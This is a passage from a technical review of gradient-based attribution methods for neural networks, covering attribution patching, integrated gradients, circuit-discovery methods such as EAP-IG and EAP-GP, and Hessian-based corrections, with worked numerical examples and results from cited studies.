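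Edin and colleagues looked for this pattern among the most important 1% of attention weights in several language models. They counted a case when at least two tokens had weights above 0.01 and nearly equal values of $g_j$. They found cases in every input, with averages between 65 and 1,200 depending on the model and dataset. The counts also depend on the chosen thresholds. In a more direct test, they lowered the two largest scores in such cases together, and the effect was consistently larger than the sum of the effects of lowering each score alone.

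Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM) addresses this by flattening the softmax during the backward pass, recomputing it at a higher temperature. If the weights are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, a temperature of 2 raises the third to 0.066. The weighted average then includes more of the third token, which contributes differently, so the gradients of the first two scores move further from zero. GIM also halves the gradient of products and freezes the normalization factors.

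To measure each change's contribution, they removed the changes one at a time. Each time, they deleted the input tokens with the highest scores and measured how much the model's prediction worsened. The table gives the results on BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions. A higher number means the scores identified more important tokens.

| Version of GIM | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.2 1B | Llama-3.2 3B | Qwen-2.5 1.5B | Qwen-2.5 3B |
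|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Without frozen normalization | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Without halved products | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Without the flattened softmax | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 |

Removing the flattened softmax makes little difference here and slightly improves the score in two models, though it matters more in some other combinations of model and dataset. So although redistribution by the softmax is common, errors from products and normalization seem to harm these attributions more.

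Edin and colleagues say an experimenter should estimate the joint effect if the intervention would change several interacting scores, and the individual effect otherwise. A change early in a model can reach later scores along so many paths that it is hard to know which case applies.

### When the whole network is flat

A plateau can occur even when no single neuron or softmax is saturated. Suppose each of ten layers halves any small deviation from a typical activation. Each layer has a slope of 0.5, which is far from zero, but the slope of all ten together is about 0.001.

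For $\sigma(20\alpha - 10)$, the earlier example with two stable regions, the gradient at $\alpha = 0$ predicts a rise of 0.0009 as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, about a thousandth of the true change. The gradient at $\alpha = 1$ is just as small, so using it instead doesn't help. For $1 - e^{-5x}$, the gradient at the steep end is at least large enough to show that the input is important.

Real plateaus are less flat than this, since the output usually rises slowly along them. Still, when two prompts lie on different plateaus, attribution patching should underestimate the effect of swapping their activations in both directions. Recomputing one softmax would not correct the underestimate, because many layers together produce the flatness.

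### Gradient scores unrelated to measured effects

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) shows that a single gradient can badly misjudge a component's importance. McCann trained a two-layer ReLU transformer with about 104,000 parameters to track nested brackets, starting from five random seeds. McCann then replaced each of ten components' activations with its average over the data, measured the change in loss, and compared this with the gradient's estimate. The correlations for the five seeds were −0.218, −0.194, −0.632, 0.110 and 0.585. In a trained Pythia model with 70 million parameters, the same comparison over its six blocks gave a correlation of 0.05, and the estimates were ten to a hundred times too small. Averaging the gradient along the path between the original activation and its replacement raised that correlation to 0.98.

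With only ten points, a correlation must reach about 0.63 in size to be statistically distinguishable from zero. The results are therefore better evidence that the gradient scores were uninformative than that they were systematically reversed.

McCann's explanation is that the gradient of the loss is small in a fully trained model, so the terms that the gradient leaves out dominate. A short calculation supports this for this kind of experiment. Let a component's output be $a = Wh + b$, let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $a$, and let angle brackets denote an average over the training data. At a minimum of the loss, the derivatives with respect to $W$ and $b$ vanish, so $\langle g h^\top\rangle = 0$ and $\langle g\rangle = 0$. The average estimate for replacing $a$ by its mean $\bar a$ is then

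$$\langle g\cdot(\bar a - a)\rangle = \langle g\rangle\cdot\bar a - \langle g\cdot Wh\rangle - \langle g\rangle\cdot b = 0 .$$

The gradient assigns zero importance to every such component, including those the model cannot do without. On a small sample of text, what remains is mostly noise. (McCann's small transformer has no biases, so there the term with $\langle g\rangle$ need not vanish.)

This argument applies to the training loss averaged over data like the training data, but not to the difference between two names' scores on a chosen pair of prompts, because training did not minimize that difference. McCann recommends path averaging as the default for checking patch effects in any converged model, but this experiment alone does not show that plain gradients fail as badly for other metrics.

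Accuracy can also differ sharply between models in the same experiment. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) applied attribution patching to two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. The study altered the instructions, patched the attention outputs in the layers that produce the robot's actions, and measured the change in the training loss. The estimates correlated with activation patching at 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 and at 0.089 in $\pi_{0.5}$. When the altered words were directions, the estimates for several layers of $\pi_{0.5}$ were near zero or slightly positive, but the measured effects were clearly negative. The study suggests a threshold or saturation as the cause but does not test this. The result for GR00T shows that gradients of a training loss can work well for interventions other than mean replacement.

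### What gradients do well

A gradient accurately predicts the effect of small changes. At $x = 1$, the gradient of $1 - e^{-5x}$ predicts that raising $x$ by 0.01 will raise the output by 0.00034, and the true rise is 0.00033. It is therefore correct to conclude that a slight adjustment to $x$ would hardly matter, but it is a mistake to conclude the same about removing $x$.

Gradients are also the only practical way to examine some models in fine detail. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Patching them one at a time would take 2.7 billion forward passes, while a single backward pass estimates the effect of each patch.

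An imperfect estimate is enough if it is only used to decide what to patch first. Kramár and colleagues tested this use by counting how many forward passes each method needed to find and confirm the components with the largest true effects. Plain attribution patching beat every alternative they tried, including patching components in random order or in groups, and AtP\* did better still. It was only somewhat less effective on two unrelated passages of text, where patching changes many things at once.

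In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy used gradient estimates to rank the connections between components and removed the least important ones. This identified the subnetworks behind particular tasks better than existing automated methods, including those that relied on activation patching.

How well the ranking works depends on what the experimenter patches. In GPT-2 small, Nanda found that it agreed well with activation patching for the outputs of attention heads, for their queries, keys and values, and for most whole layers, but poorly for the full residual stream and the first MLP layer. Normalization probably explains much of the residual stream result, since the linear approximation to normalization breaks down when a patch replaces the whole stream. Nanda suggests that the first MLP layer acts as an extension of the token embeddings,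 which take a limited set of discrete values, so there is little reason to expect a linear approximation to work between them.

A few such components can spoil an otherwise useful set of estimates. In a GPT-2 example from *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026), four components account for 80% of the total error. Concentrated errors may also help explain the correlation of 0.006 that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found for MLP outputs in GPT-2 large, since a single extreme value can greatly lower a correlation.

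Patching the highest-scoring components reveals which scores were too high, but not which important components scored too low. To check for these, Kramár and colleagues propose a statistical test. They patch many random subsets of the components outside the top of the ranking, and for each component compare the average effect of the subsets that include it with that of the subsets that don't. They use these differences to calculate an upper bound, at a chosen confidence level, on the largest effect of any of these components. The test assumes that the effects of components patched together roughly add up, which is least safe when several components do the same job.

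## Integrating the gradient along a path

Averaging the gradient over the entire change in input, instead of taking it at one end, accounts exactly for the change in output, even if the function saturates. Dividing the change in output among several inputs is harder because each input's share depends on the starting point and the path.

### Integrated gradients

Let $F$ be one output of a network, $x$ the input and $x'$ the baseline. Move from $x'$ to $x$ in a straight line, so that a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the input is $x' + \alpha(x - x')$. By the chain rule, the output changes at the rate $\nabla F\cdot(x - x')$. The fundamental theorem of calculus says that adding up this rate over the path gives the total change:

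$$F(x) - F(x') = \sum_i\,(x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha .$$

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, used the $i$-th term of this sum as the attribution for input $i$ and named the method integrated gradients. The attributions therefore add up to the difference in output, a property called completeness. Economists had long used the same formula to divide the cost of a project among its participants.

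The method handles the saturated function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ correctly. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change in $x$ gives $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, the full change in output.

The theorem requires the gradient to exist along the path, as it always does for a smooth network. For a ReLU network, it may not exist if the path runs along a kink, as it does for $\max(x_1, x_2)$ between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) shows that attributions for networks with ReLU and max functions coincide with those for their softplus approximations. A softplus version of the maximum is symmetric in its two inputs, so each gets half the attribution.

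### The path-averaged Jacobian

For a network $f$ with several outputs, the same argument applies to each output and gives a matrix, the path-averaged Jacobian:

$$\bar J = \int_0^1 J\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha, \qquad f(x) - f(x') = \bar J\,(x - x').$$

This is an exact linear account of one finite change. In a ReLU network, $J$ is constant in each linear region, so the integral becomes a weighted average

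$$\bar J = \sum_r \lambda_r J_r ,$$

where $J_r$ is the Jacobian of region $r$ and $\lambda_r$ is the share of the path inside it.

Take the two-neuron ReLU network from the first section and patch its second input from 0.5 to 2, with the first input held at 2. The path crosses a boundary at $x_2 = 1$, a third of the way along. The Jacobian is $(1, 7)$ before the boundary and $(3, 3)$ after it, so

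$$\bar J = \tfrac13(1, 7) + \tfrac23(3, 3) = (2.33,\ 4.33).$$

The predicted change is $4.33 \times 1.5 = 6.5$, which is exactly right. The map of the starting region gave 10.5.

Integrating the gradient along a path doesn't require linear regions, so it also works for a smooth network. With SiLU in place of ReLU, the tangent map at the start of the path predicts a change of 10.25 for the same patch, while the true change is 6.83. The derivative with respect to $x_2$ averages 4.555 along the path, and multiplying this average by the change in $x_2$, 1.5, gives the true change.

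However, $\bar J$ summarizes only the change between the chosen endpoints, whereas a region's affine map predicts every change inside the region. If we use the ReLU network's $\bar J$ to predict the effect of patching the second input from 0.5 to 0.8, we get 1.3 instead of 2.1. For a rise in the first input from 2 to 3, we get 2.33 instead of 1. Like the gate-frozen map, $\bar J$ is also only one of many matrices that exactly fit the change between these endpoints.

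### The number of steps

A computer can evaluate the gradient at only finitely many points. For $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ between 0 and 1, the gradient falls from 5 to 0.034. If we divide the path into five equal steps and take the gradient at the middle of each, we get

$$\frac{3.033 + 1.116 + 0.410 + 0.151 + 0.056}{5} = 0.953 ,$$

compared with an exact change of 0.993. The formula in Sundararajan and colleagues' paper takes the gradient at the end of each step instead, which is much less accurate for this function.

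| Steps | Gradient at the middle of each step | Gradient at the end of each step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.410 | 0.034 |
| 5 | 0.953 | 0.578 |
| 20 | 0.991 | 0.874 |
| 100 | 0.993 | 0.969 |

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum of the attributions within 5% of the true change in output, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model because it was highly nonlinear. They advise developers to compare the two values and add steps if they are not close.

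This check can miss errors that cancel. For example, the output of $(1 - e^{-5x_1}) - (1 - e^{-5x_2})$ does not change when both inputs go from 0 to 1. Five steps with the gradient at the end of each give attributions of 0.578 and −0.578, which sum to the correct total of zero even though each is 42% too small in magnitude.

### Dependence on the path and the baseline

The straight line is one choice among many. Along any smooth path $\gamma(\alpha)$ from $x'$ to $x$, the attribution for input $i$ becomes

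$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(\alpha)\big)\,\frac{d\gamma_i}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha ,$$

and the attributions still sum to $F(x) - F(x')$. How they divide the sum can change completely. The table shows this for $F = x_1x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$.

| Baseline | Path | Credit to $x_1$ | Credit to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Straight | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0) | Raise $x_1$, then $x_2$ | 0 | 1 |
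| (0, 0) | Raise $x_2$, then $x_1$ | 1 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0) | Straight | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| (−1, −1) | Straight | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, raising $x_1$ has no effect while $x_2$ is still zero, so all the credit goes to $x_2$. Neither input should get all the credit, because the output rises only if both inputs do.

Only interactions between inputs cause path dependence. For a smooth function of two inputs, Green's theorem implies that the credit to $x_1$ along two paths differs by the integral of $\partial^2 F/\partial x_1\partial x_2$ over the area between them. For $x_1x_2$ this derivative is 1 everywhere, and the area between the straight path and either path along the axes is 0.5, so switching from the straight path to either of the others changes the credit to $x_1$ by 0.5. A function without interactions, such as $3x_1 + x_2^2$, gives the same attributions on every path.

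The attributions divide up the change in output between the baseline $x'$ and the input $x$, so they depend on the choice of baseline. In the last row of the table, the output is 1 at both ends, so there is no change to divide. A feature that has the same value in $x$ and $x'$ always gets zero attribution on a straight path. With a black image as the baseline, black pixels therefore get no credit, even if a classifier recognizes an animal by its black stripes. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero and no signal. For text they use embeddings of zero, which match no real token. They argue that this works because training tends to give unimportant words short embedding vectors.

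Activation patching uses the other prompt as a more specific baseline. With the Louvre and Colosseum prompts, the attributions divide up the difference between the model's scores on the two, which is usually what the experimenter wants to explain.

### What the axioms assume

Sundararajan and colleagues justified their method by listing axioms that any attribution method should satisfy. Each axiom involves an assumption that a researcher might reject.

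| Axiom | Requirement | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The attributions sum to $F(x) - F(x')$ | Single inputs can share out the whole change, including the effects of interactions |
| Sensitivity | If $x$ and $x'$ differ in one input and their outputs differ, that input gets a nonzero attribution | The chosen baseline is the right comparison |
| Dummy | An input on which $F$ never depends gets zero | Dependence counts even at unrealistic inputs |
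| Linearity | The attributions for $aF + bG$ are $a$ times those for $F$ plus $b$ times those for $G$ | Attributions should add whenever outputs do |
| Implementation invariance | Networks with identical outputs on every input get identical attributions | Only the function matters, not how a network computes it |
| Symmetry | Inputs that play the same role and have the same values in $x$, and in $x'$, get equal attributions | Equal roles deserve equal credit |

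A plain gradient violates sensitivity on saturated functions. Completeness implies sensitivity, because if only one input changes, it must receive the entire difference.

Implementation invariance is an odd requirement for researchers who study mechanisms, because two networks may produce the same outputs by different internal steps, and these researchers want to find those steps. The axiom is more reasonable when the only question is which inputs mattered.

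Sundararajan and colleagues claim that path methods are the only ones that satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance, and that among these only the straight-path method is symmetric. The first claim is too strong as stated, because averaging the attributions from several paths preserves all four properties. They discuss such an average themselves, the Shapley–Shubik method, which changes the inputs one at a time and averages over every order. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$, it gives each input 0.5. Integrated gradients gives $x_1$ the full 1, because $x_1$ is smaller than $x_2$ all along the straight path. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two results "somewhat subjective".

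Lundstrom and Razaviyayn note that later work found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and they give four sets of axioms that uniquely identify integrated gradients within a class of attribution methods. One set replaces symmetry with a stronger condition called symmetric monotonicity. Such theorems show which axioms a researcher accepts by choosing the method, but they cannot establish that those axioms suit a particular question.

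### DeepLIFT and the slopes of chords

DeepLIFT is an older method that also compares the input with a baseline. As Sundararajan and colleagues describe it, DeepLIFT replaces derivatives with "discrete gradients" and combines them through a modified form of backpropagation. In the simplest version, each unit's slope is

$$\frac{\varphi(z) - \varphi(z')}{z - z'} ,$$

the slope of the chord between its values on the two inputs. A gate-frozen map uses the same chord for an ungated GELU or SiLU unit, but always starts it at zero.

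For an MLP with one hidden layer, this gives the same attributions as integrated gradients. Each pre-activation changes at a constant rate as the input moves along a straight line, so a unit's average slope over the path is the slope of its chord. With more layers the results can differ, because the average of a product is not generally the product of the averages.

An example from Sundararajan and colleagues compares two networks that compute the same function:

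$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big), \qquad g = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big).$$

At the input $(3, 1)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$, integrated gradients gives 1.5 to $x_1$ and −0.5 to $x_2$ in both networks. Chord slopes give the same result for $f$, but 2 and −1 for $g$. In $g$, the inner neuron that reads $x_1$ is on for the last two thirds of the path, so its chord has slope 2/3. The outer neuron's chord has slope 1, so $x_1$ gets $3 \times \frac23 \times 1 = 2$. But the outer neuron is on for only the second half of the path, so changes in $x_1$ affect the output only there, and integrated gradients gives $3 \times \frac12 = 1.5$.

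### Integrated gradients for circuit edges

If an experimenter patches one activation, integrating the gradient along the path from its original value to its patched value gives the exact effect, apart from the error of using finitely many steps. But a single forward pass with the patch gives the same answer, so integration saves computation only if the same path is used for many components at once.

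Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, used a shared path to find circuits, small subnetworks that account for a model's behavior on a task. An edge in a circuit carries the output of one component $u$ to the input of a later component $v$. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of patching an edge by multiplying the change in $u$'s output by the gradient at $v$'s input. Their method, EAP-IG, averages that gradient over $m$ blends of the two prompts' embeddings:

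$$(z_u' - z_u)\cdot\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^m \nabla_v L\Big(z' + \tfrac km (z - z')\Big),$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, $z_u$ and $z_u'$ are $u$'s outputs on them, and $L$ is the loss.

Because the inputs change together along the shared path, the estimate for each input can differ from the effect of patching that input alone. Suppose the output is $x_1x_2$, the clean input is $(1,1)$ and the corrupted input is $(0,0)$. Patching $x_1$ alone lowers the output by 1, as the gradient at the clean input correctly predicts. Along the shared path $x_2$ falls too, so $x_1$ is assigned only 0.5. The shared path helps when either input can substitute for the other. For $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$, the gradient at $(1,1)$ and single patches both miss the joint effect, but the shared path assigns 0.5 to each input.

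Hanna and colleagues tested the method on six tasks in GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 edges between its attention heads and MLPs. They scored the edges, assembled circuits of 30 to 2,000 edges with a greedy search, and replaced the activations on all other edges with those from the corrupted prompt. They then measured faithfulness, which is 1 when the circuit performs like the full model and 0 when it performs like the model on corrupted prompts.

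With the task's own metric, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on every task. When the task was to name a country from its capital, EAP-IG's faithfulness was higher by at least 0.2 at every circuit size. On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful below 1,000 edges, partly because they omitted the essential edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP. When the task was to name the right person in a sentence about two people, both methods leveled off near 0.6 faithfulness, while circuits found using activation patching scores exceeded 0.8. In GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, EAP-IG also beat EAP wherever the two differed clearly.

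The improvement did not come from more accurate estimates of individual patches, since EAP-IG's average error was about the same as EAP's. Its scores correlated better with the true effects, at above 0.8 on every task, but its ranking of all the edges was further from the true ranking than EAP's and was closer only for roughly the top 50. Hanna and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG scores the most important edges correctly. The shared path may also help, because a test of faithfulness corrupts thousands of edges together, as the path does.

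The EAP-IG experiments used five steps, but three were enough. EAP-IG beat the average of just two gradients, one on the clean prompt and one on the corrupted prompt, on only one of the six tasks. That average is exact if the gradient changes at a constant rate, as in a bilinear layer. For $1 - e^{-5x}$ it gives 2.52 instead of 0.993, so it may have worked well on the tasks because a useful ranking needs little accuracy.

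Integration also allows KL divergence to be the loss. Its gradient is zero on the clean prompt, so plain EAP scores every edge zero, but the gradient is not zero on the blended inputs.

### Paths that depend on the model

A straight path is chosen without regard to where the model is sensitive. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, plotted the gradient for one edge and found it close to zero on the first and last fifths of the path, as one would expect if the endpoints lay in different stable regions. They regard this as a flaw in EAP-IG. A flat stretch doesn't by itself make the result wrong, since the output doesn't change there and the stretch should add nothing to the integral, but it does mean that some of the five gradient evaluations yield little information.

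Their method, EAP-GP, uses a path that depends on the model. At each step it moves the activation in the direction that most quickly brings the model's output closer to the output for the corrupted activation. Guided integrated gradients, an earlier method for image classifiers, first moves the inputs with the smallest partial derivatives, to avoid steep areas.

The table compares circuits in GPT-2 small that keep 2.5% of the edges.

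| Method | Faithfulness, naming the right person | Faithfulness, choosing a later year | Time for the first task |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 56.9% | 96.3% | 12.6 s |
| EAP-IG | 62.4% | 97.6% | 49.7 s |
| EAP-GP | 80.1% | 99.8% | 232.5 s |

The gain on the first task is large, but despite its name, EAP-GP does not integrate the gradient along its path. On a curved path, completeness requires multiplying each gradient by the movement at that step. EAP-GP instead averages the gradients and multiplies the average by the total change. For example, take the function $1 - e^{-5x}$ and the path $x = \alpha^2$, with $\alpha$ going from 0 to 1. This path moves slowly at the start, where the function is steep, so steep gradients are overrepresented in the average. The correct integral is 0.993, but the average gradient times the total change is 1.98. The update rule also does not guarantee that the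 path ends at the corrupted activation.

Zhang and colleagues also report that using more than five steps sometimes lowered faithfulness, whereas a finer approximation of an integral should converge. EAP-GP is therefore better understood as an edge-ranking method that worked well on these tasks than as a more accurate attribution method.

### Random points and learned scores

Expected gradients averages over many baselines instead of relying on one, and evaluates the gradient at one random point on each path. A single evaluation is very noisy, with a mean of 0.993 and a standard deviation of 1.23 for $1 - e^{-5x}$. But the errors average to zero, so averaging over 100 similar examples reduces the typical error to about 0.12.

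In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) tested a version of expected gradients that draws its baselines from matched pairs of prompts. They used the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which has 12 combinations of task and language model. Its main score is the area under the curve of faithfulness against the share of components kept, from 0.1% to 100%. A random ranking scores about 0.25.

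Matryoshka attribution learns a score for each component. Each training step draws a random number $k$ and turns the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to $k$. A component with weight $t$ outputs $t$ times its normal activation plus $1 - t$ times its activation on the other prompt. Training adjusts the scores to preserve the model's original answer.

Before training, all the scores are equal, so each of the $N$ components has weight $t = k/N$. Choosing $k$ at random therefore gives a random point on the straight path from the fully patched model to the unpatched one. Arora and colleagues prove that, with ordinary gradient descent and many components, the expected first update is proportional to integrated gradients with weight $6t(1-t)$ at each point, minus the average over all components. Later updates leave this path because the scores are no longer equal.

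The table gives average scores on the benchmark's validation data.

| Method | Ranking components | Ranking edges |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at one point | 0.46 | |
| Integrated gradients, 5 steps | 0.82 | 1.56 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1.30 | 1.61 |
| Integrated gradients, 30 steps | 1.29 | |
| Expected gradients | 1.31 | 1.59 |
| Matryoshka attribution without learning | 1.33 | |
| Matryoshka attribution | 2.06 | 6.59 |

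Five steps were too few for ranking components. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, on the task of naming the right person, the ranking from five steps scored 0.25, no better than a random one, while the ranking from ten scored 1.37. Expected gradients, using a single gradient per example, did as well on average as ten steps. Hanna and colleagues' finding that three steps are enough therefore does not hold for every model and unit of analysis.

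The integrated gradients rows use EAP-IG's shortcut, which multiplies the average gradient by the total change in a component's activation. Internal activations generally do not move in a straight line even when the inputs do, so the correct calculation, called conductance, multiplies each gradient by the activation's change at that step. Conductance scored 0.83 with five steps, almost the same as the shortcut's 0.82.

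Learning accounts for most of Matryoshka attribution's advantage, since the version without it scored about the same as integrated gradients. On the benchmark's secret test set, the full method averages 5.6 on edges, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. However, faithfulness here has no upper limit, and 5.6 means the circuits favor the right answer over the alternative several times as strongly as the full model does. A method can achieve this by leaving out components that oppose the right answer, which makes the circuit a less accurate copy of the model.

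Arora and colleagues acknowledge the missing limit and also note that the score gives most of its weight to large circuits. On a second measure, which counts correct answers and gives more weight to small circuits, Matryoshka attribution either beat integrated gradients or scored slightly lower, depending on the type of component. The case for replacing integrated gradients is therefore weaker if the goal is to find a small circuit.

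### Stability across prompts and methods

Integrated gradients explains one pair of inputs at a time, but a circuit is supposed to describe a whole task. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) computed the exact effect of patching every edge of GPT-2 small on each prompt of one task. Even these exact effects varied greatly from prompt to prompt. They found that the approximations EAP and EAP-IG added further noise, and that small changes in the data or settings led to very different circuits. They recommend repeating the analysis on resampled data and reporting how much the circuits vary.

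Much of this variation is expected because each pair of prompts has its own path-averaged Jacobian. More integration steps would reduce the approximation error for each pair but not the differences between pairs.

The choice of method matters too. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared EAP-IG with relevance patching, which uses frozen gates, on six tasks in five models. The two methods' component scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. For the same task, the two methods' circuits had an overlap of 0.23 (the number of shared components divided by the number in either circuit). EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56.

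Li and Subramani also measured how much accuracy fell when they removed each circuit from the model. With EAP-IG, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. For relevance patching, the difference was 5.4 points. EAP-IG's circuits in the two Gemma 2 models consisted almost entirely of MLP blocks, which many tasks probably need. A circuit can therefore pass a faithfulness test without being specific to its task.

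### Points that no real input reaches

A common objection to integrated gradients is that the points between two real inputs are not real inputs. A blend of the embeddings of "Louvre" and "Colosseum" corresponds to no word, and a network may behave strangely there. In the experiments on plateaus, language models responded differently to real activations than to artificial ones with similar statistics, which gives the objection some empirical support.

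This objection doesn't affect the total, because the equation holds however the network behaves along the path. Only the division among inputs depends on the intermediate points. Using similar prompts as endpoints also shortens the path, which Hanna and colleagues suggest is one reason EAP-IG needs so few steps. A photograph and a black image, by comparison, are far apart. Activation patching has a similar weakness, since it combines activations from two prompts in a way that may not occur with any single prompt. But it tests one such combination, and the experimenter can see the result, while an integral merges the gradients from many points.

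### One boundary can supply most of the integral

If the endpoints lie on two plateaus, almost all of the change in output happens at the jump between them. For $\sigma(20\alpha - 10)$, the middle fifth of the path contributes 76% of the integral. The attributions then mostly reflect what the output is sensitive to as it switches from one answer to the other, which may differ from what it is sensitive to at either real input.

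This is appropriate for explaining why the two outputs differ, because the difference arises at the jump, but it is less useful for explaining what keeps the model's answer stable on one side. The baseline also determines which jump the path crosses, so two baselines can give different attributions without either being wrong.

Sharp jumps also make step error much worse. With five midpoint steps, the estimated change in $\sigma(100\alpha - 50)$ is 5.0, because one point falls exactly on the jump. If the jump moves from 0.5 to 0.6, it falls between two points and the estimate is 0.002. The true change is 1 in both cases. The experimenter can detect both errors by comparing the sum of the attributions with the true change, and can then place more points near the jump.

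### An impossibility theorem

Arora and colleagues describe a theorem by Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim (2024) about attribution methods that are both complete and linear, such as integrated gradients. According to the theorem, any such method can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model responds to local changes in its input.

For example, the functions $x$ and $3x - 2x^2$ both equal 0 at $x = 0$ and 1 at $x = 1$, so integrated gradients from 0 to 1 gives an attribution of 1 for each. But their slopes at $x = 1$ are 1 and −1, respectively, so the attribution doesn't indicate whether a slight increase in $x$ would raise or lower the output.

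The gradient at $x$ is the right tool for a local question, but integrated gradients deliberately replaces it. Integrated gradients still accounts exactly for the change in output from $x'$ to $x$, and the theorem does not contradict this. The theorem rules out the common practice of using the attributions to predict what would happen if someone changed one input and left the others alone. For the function $x_1x_2$ at $x=(1,1)$ with baseline $(0,0)$, the attribution for $x_1$ is 0.5, but setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output by 1.

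The theorem does not apply to Matryoshka attribution because the method is neither complete nor linear. Adding a constant to all of its scores changes their sum but not the ranking or anything else the method computes. Arora and colleagues also argue that it is the kind of method Bilodeau and colleagues called for, one that optimizes directly for the task at hand. Its training rewards keeping the model's answer while many components are patched, so its scores may suit that purpose but poorly predict the effect of a small change in a single component.

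## Correcting the gradient with curvature

Integrated gradients improves on a single gradient by taking more gradients along the path. An experimenter can instead use the second derivatives at the starting point. This removes most of the error for a small patch, but can make the estimate worse for a large one.

### The second-order estimate

Let $M(a)$ be the output score as a function of one activation $a$, and suppose a patch changes $a$ by $\delta$. Adding half the quadratic form of the Hessian $H$ to the attribution patching estimate gives

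$$\hat\Delta_2 = \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H(a)\,\delta .$$

The remaining error is

$$\int_0^1 (1-t)\;\delta^\top\big[H(a+t\delta) - H(a)\big]\,\delta\;dt .$$

If the Hessian changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance along the path, the bracket has norm at most $Lt\lVert\delta\rVert$. Since $t(1-t)$ integrates to 1/6, the error is at most $L\lVert\delta\rVert^3/6$. Halving a small patch therefore cuts the error to about an eighth, compared with a quarter for the gradient alone.

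In the two-neuron SiLU network, raising the second input from 0.5 to 2 changes the output by 6.83, while the gradient predicts 10.25. Adding the quadratic term, −2.19, lowers the estimate to 8.06 and removes about two thirds of the error.

The correction works less well for the saturating function $1 - e^{-5x}$. From $x = 0$ to $x = 1$, the gradient predicts a rise of 5 and the quadratic term subtracts 12.5, giving −7.5 for a true change of 0.993. The correction doubles the error and gives the estimate the wrong sign because it assumes that the strong curvature at $x = 0$ persists to $x = 1$. From 1 to 0, the correction only improves the estimate from −0.034 to −0.118, when the true change is −0.993. Both derivatives are close to zero on a plateau, so curvature at the starting point does little to correct for saturation.

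### Hessian-vector products

For a residual stream vector with 4,096 entries, the Hessian has about 16.8 million. The estimate needs only the single number $\delta^\top H\delta$, and Pearlmutter (1994), in *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian*, showed how to compute the vector $H\delta$ exactly for about the cost of a gradient. With ordinary automatic differentiation the steps are:

1. Run the model and compute the gradient $g = \nabla M(a)$ with a backward pass, keeping a record of the operations that produced $g$.
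2. Form the number $s = g\cdot\delta$, treating $\delta$ as a constant.
3. Run a second backward pass from $s$ to $a$. The derivative of $s$ with respect to $a_i$ is $\sum_j H_{ij}\delta_j$, so this pass returns $H\delta$.
4. Take the dot product with $\delta$ and halve it.

For $M = a_1^2a_2$ at $(1, 2)$ with $\delta = (0.1, 0.2)$, the gradient is $(2a_1a_2,\ a_1^2)$, and its dot product with $\delta$ is $s = 0.2a_1a_2 + 0.2a_1^2$. At $(1, 2)$, $s = 0.6$, which is the change estimated from the gradient alone. The gradient of $s$, with $\delta$ held fixed, is $(0.2a_2 + 0.4a_1,\ 0.2a_1) = (0.8, 0.2)$, and half its dot product with $\delta$ is 0.06. Adding this correction gives an estimate of 0.66, and the true change is 0.662.

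In *How to compute Hessian-vector products?*, a post on ICLR Blogposts, Dagréou, Ablin and colleagues (2024) timed Hessian-vector products on two image models and the language model BERT. In the software library JAX, a Hessian-vector product took two to three times as long as a gradient. In PyTorch, it took four to five times as long for the two transformers. They differentiated with respect to the weights, but the procedure is the same for activations.

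### Tests on language models

Zhang and Wang used this product to correct attribution patching in models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. In their main experiments, they patched the outputs of single attention heads and measured the log-probability of the correct next token.

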